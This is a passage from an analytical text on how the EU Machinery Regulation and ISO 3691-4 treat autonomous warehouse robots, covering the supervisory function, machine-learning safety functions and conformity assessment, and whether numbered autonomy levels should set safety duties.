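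A mine needs a rule for mixed traffic, such as requiring a screen in every vehicle that shows the trucks' planned paths, as soon as one driverless truck shares a road with people. A defender of levels could reply that a high level might have triggered such a rule, but the need for it doesn't depend on the truck's level.

### The supervisor in the EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, so a robot sold in the European Union in December 2026 still comes under the directive. The regulation does not apply to seagoing ships or the machinery on board them, so it does not affect the reference ship.

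The European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions within its travel and working area "without permanent interaction of an operator". The reference robot meets this definition because it stops for people without help. Its route-planning ability does not affect whether it qualifies.

Such a machine must stay in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or be able to detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles. The manufacturer's risk assessment determines whether it needs one or both. As with the zones in ISO 3691-4, the protection required depends on whether anyone can get near the machine.

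Where relevant, the machine must also have a "supervisory function" that sends information and alerts to a person at a distance. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time and can only order the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position. These orders are possible only if the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working.

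When a fallen carton blocks the reference robot, the operator can look at the aisle through a camera, ask a colleague to move the carton, and then restart the robot. The operator could also send it to a safe place at the side. Steering it around the carton with a joystick would go beyond the supervisory function. For that, the manufacturer would presumably have to provide a separate remote-control mode, which must stop the robot automatically if, for example, the driver loses control or the control signal disappears.

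The robot's control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order. If the supervisor presses "start" while somebody is standing in the protective field, the robot must stay where it is. Constrained autonomy on a ship depends on a maximum response time, but the regulation sets none for the supervisor, and such a limit is hardly necessary for a robot that can stop safely.

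The rule that a machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive could cause trouble in practice. Under a strict reading, a failure of the warehouse's wireless network could stop all forty robots at once, even though each could still detect people. Some might stop in front of an emergency exit. The European Union requires that a lost connection must not create a hazard, so the manufacturer would also have to plan for robots blocking an exit.

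Adding route planning to an older vehicle can also give whoever does it the legal duties of a manufacturer. Under European Union law, this happens when a software change is a "substantial modification", meaning that the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. For example, if a warehouse's own engineers let a wire-guided cart use the ramp, and the cart then needs a new scanner that changes its safety control system, the warehouse could take on these duties.

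### Safety functions that learn

The regulation uses the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in several provisions on machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". It does not define or number the levels, and no duty increases from one level to the next. The control system of any such machine must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct the machine to keep it safe. Where software performs a safety function, the system must also be able to record data about its safety decisions, and these data must be kept for a year.

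The type of assessment required depends on whether machine learning performs a safety function. An ordinary device for detecting people, such as a laser scanner, is in Part B of the regulation's list of higher-risk products. Its manufacturer can assess it without an outside body if suitable harmonised standards exist and the manufacturer follows them. A detector with self-evolving behaviour that relies on machine learning is in Part A, which always requires an independent assessment.

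If the reference robot uses machine learning only to choose faster routes, it stays out of Part A, even though its level of autonomy might be higher than that of a simple cart whose camera uses machine learning. This is reasonable because a camera that fails to recognise a crouching person could kill someone, while a bad route only wastes time.

It is unclear exactly which systems Part A covers, because the regulation's main list of terms does not define "self-evolving". The term plainly covers a camera system that continues to learn in the warehouse. However, many systems learn only at the factory, and the manufacturer then freezes them. Because their behaviour no longer evolves, a manufacturer could argue that Part A does not apply. That argument is hard to accept on safety grounds, whatever its legal merits, because failing to detect a person is equally dangerous in both kinds of system.

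The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, explains that software serving only performance, automation or convenience has no safety function under the AI Act. This depends on the purpose the provider intends. A provider might sell a route planner purely to save time, and a warehouse might then rely on it to keep robots off the forbidden ramp, even though nobody had assessed it for that safety use.

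The same amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, requires the European Commission to add the relevant AI requirements for such systems to the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a person detector that uses AI could otherwise have needed one assessment under the AI Act and another under the Machinery Regulation. Until those requirements take effect, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in any case.

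The revision of ISO 3691-4 will fill only some of the gaps. DIN's *Flurförderzeuge* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has an annex that links it to the Machinery Regulation, as well as new clauses on speed limits and lost communication. But the draft's scope excludes the supervisory function, self-evolving behaviour and protection against tampering with software, which are among the regulation's main additions. Manufacturers who follow the standard will still need another way to show that a robot meets those requirements. Comments on the draft closed only in August 2026, so the new edition is unlikely to be ready when the regulation starts to apply.

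### Whether these rules should have levels

One argument for levels is that safety duties should increase as human oversight decreases. An operator who has to approve every start has a chance to notice a child in the aisle or a badly stacked pallet. A robot that starts by itself lacks that check, so a rule that treats both kinds of robot alike may be too lax for the one that starts by itself or too strict for the one that needs approval. The proposed ARC scheme applies this principle by requiring more evidence for each step towards autonomy.

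Levels could also help small companies. A warehouse owner with no safety engineer might find a list of requirements for Level 3 robots much easier to use than a risk assessment done from scratch. The European Union already refers to "varying levels of autonomy", which is another reason for it to define them.

The main reply is that a supervisor cannot prevent most of the accidents that these rules address. The reference robot needs 1.3 seconds to stop from full speed, and an operator supervising forty robots would take longer than that to find the right camera. The scanner has to work whether or not anyone is watching, so the operator matters much less than on a ship. A scale based on the operator's role therefore measures something that has little effect on whether the robot hits anyone.

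Autonomy levels might weaken protection. If a lower level meant fewer duties, a manufacturer could add a nominal supervisor to qualify for it and avoid paying for a better scanner. Under the present rules, adding a supervisor does not permit a cheaper scanner, because the scanner's performance level depends on the injury it has to prevent.

The argument about starting is better, but it does not require a scale of autonomy levels. ISO 3691-4 already has a clause on automatic restart, and a committee can tighten it for trucks that carry unstable loads without deciding how autonomous those trucks are. The committee can also tighten the rules for loading this way, since loading often still depends on a person's judgement.

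Small companies do need simpler guidance, but a few standard site descriptions would probably work better for them than levels, for example "level floor, trained staff, no blind corners, 1.5 metres per second". An owner can check each of those by walking around the building with a tape measure. Manufacturers need a definition of "self-evolving" more urgently than one of "levels of autonomy", because it determines whether an independent body must assess a factory-trained detector before they can sell it.
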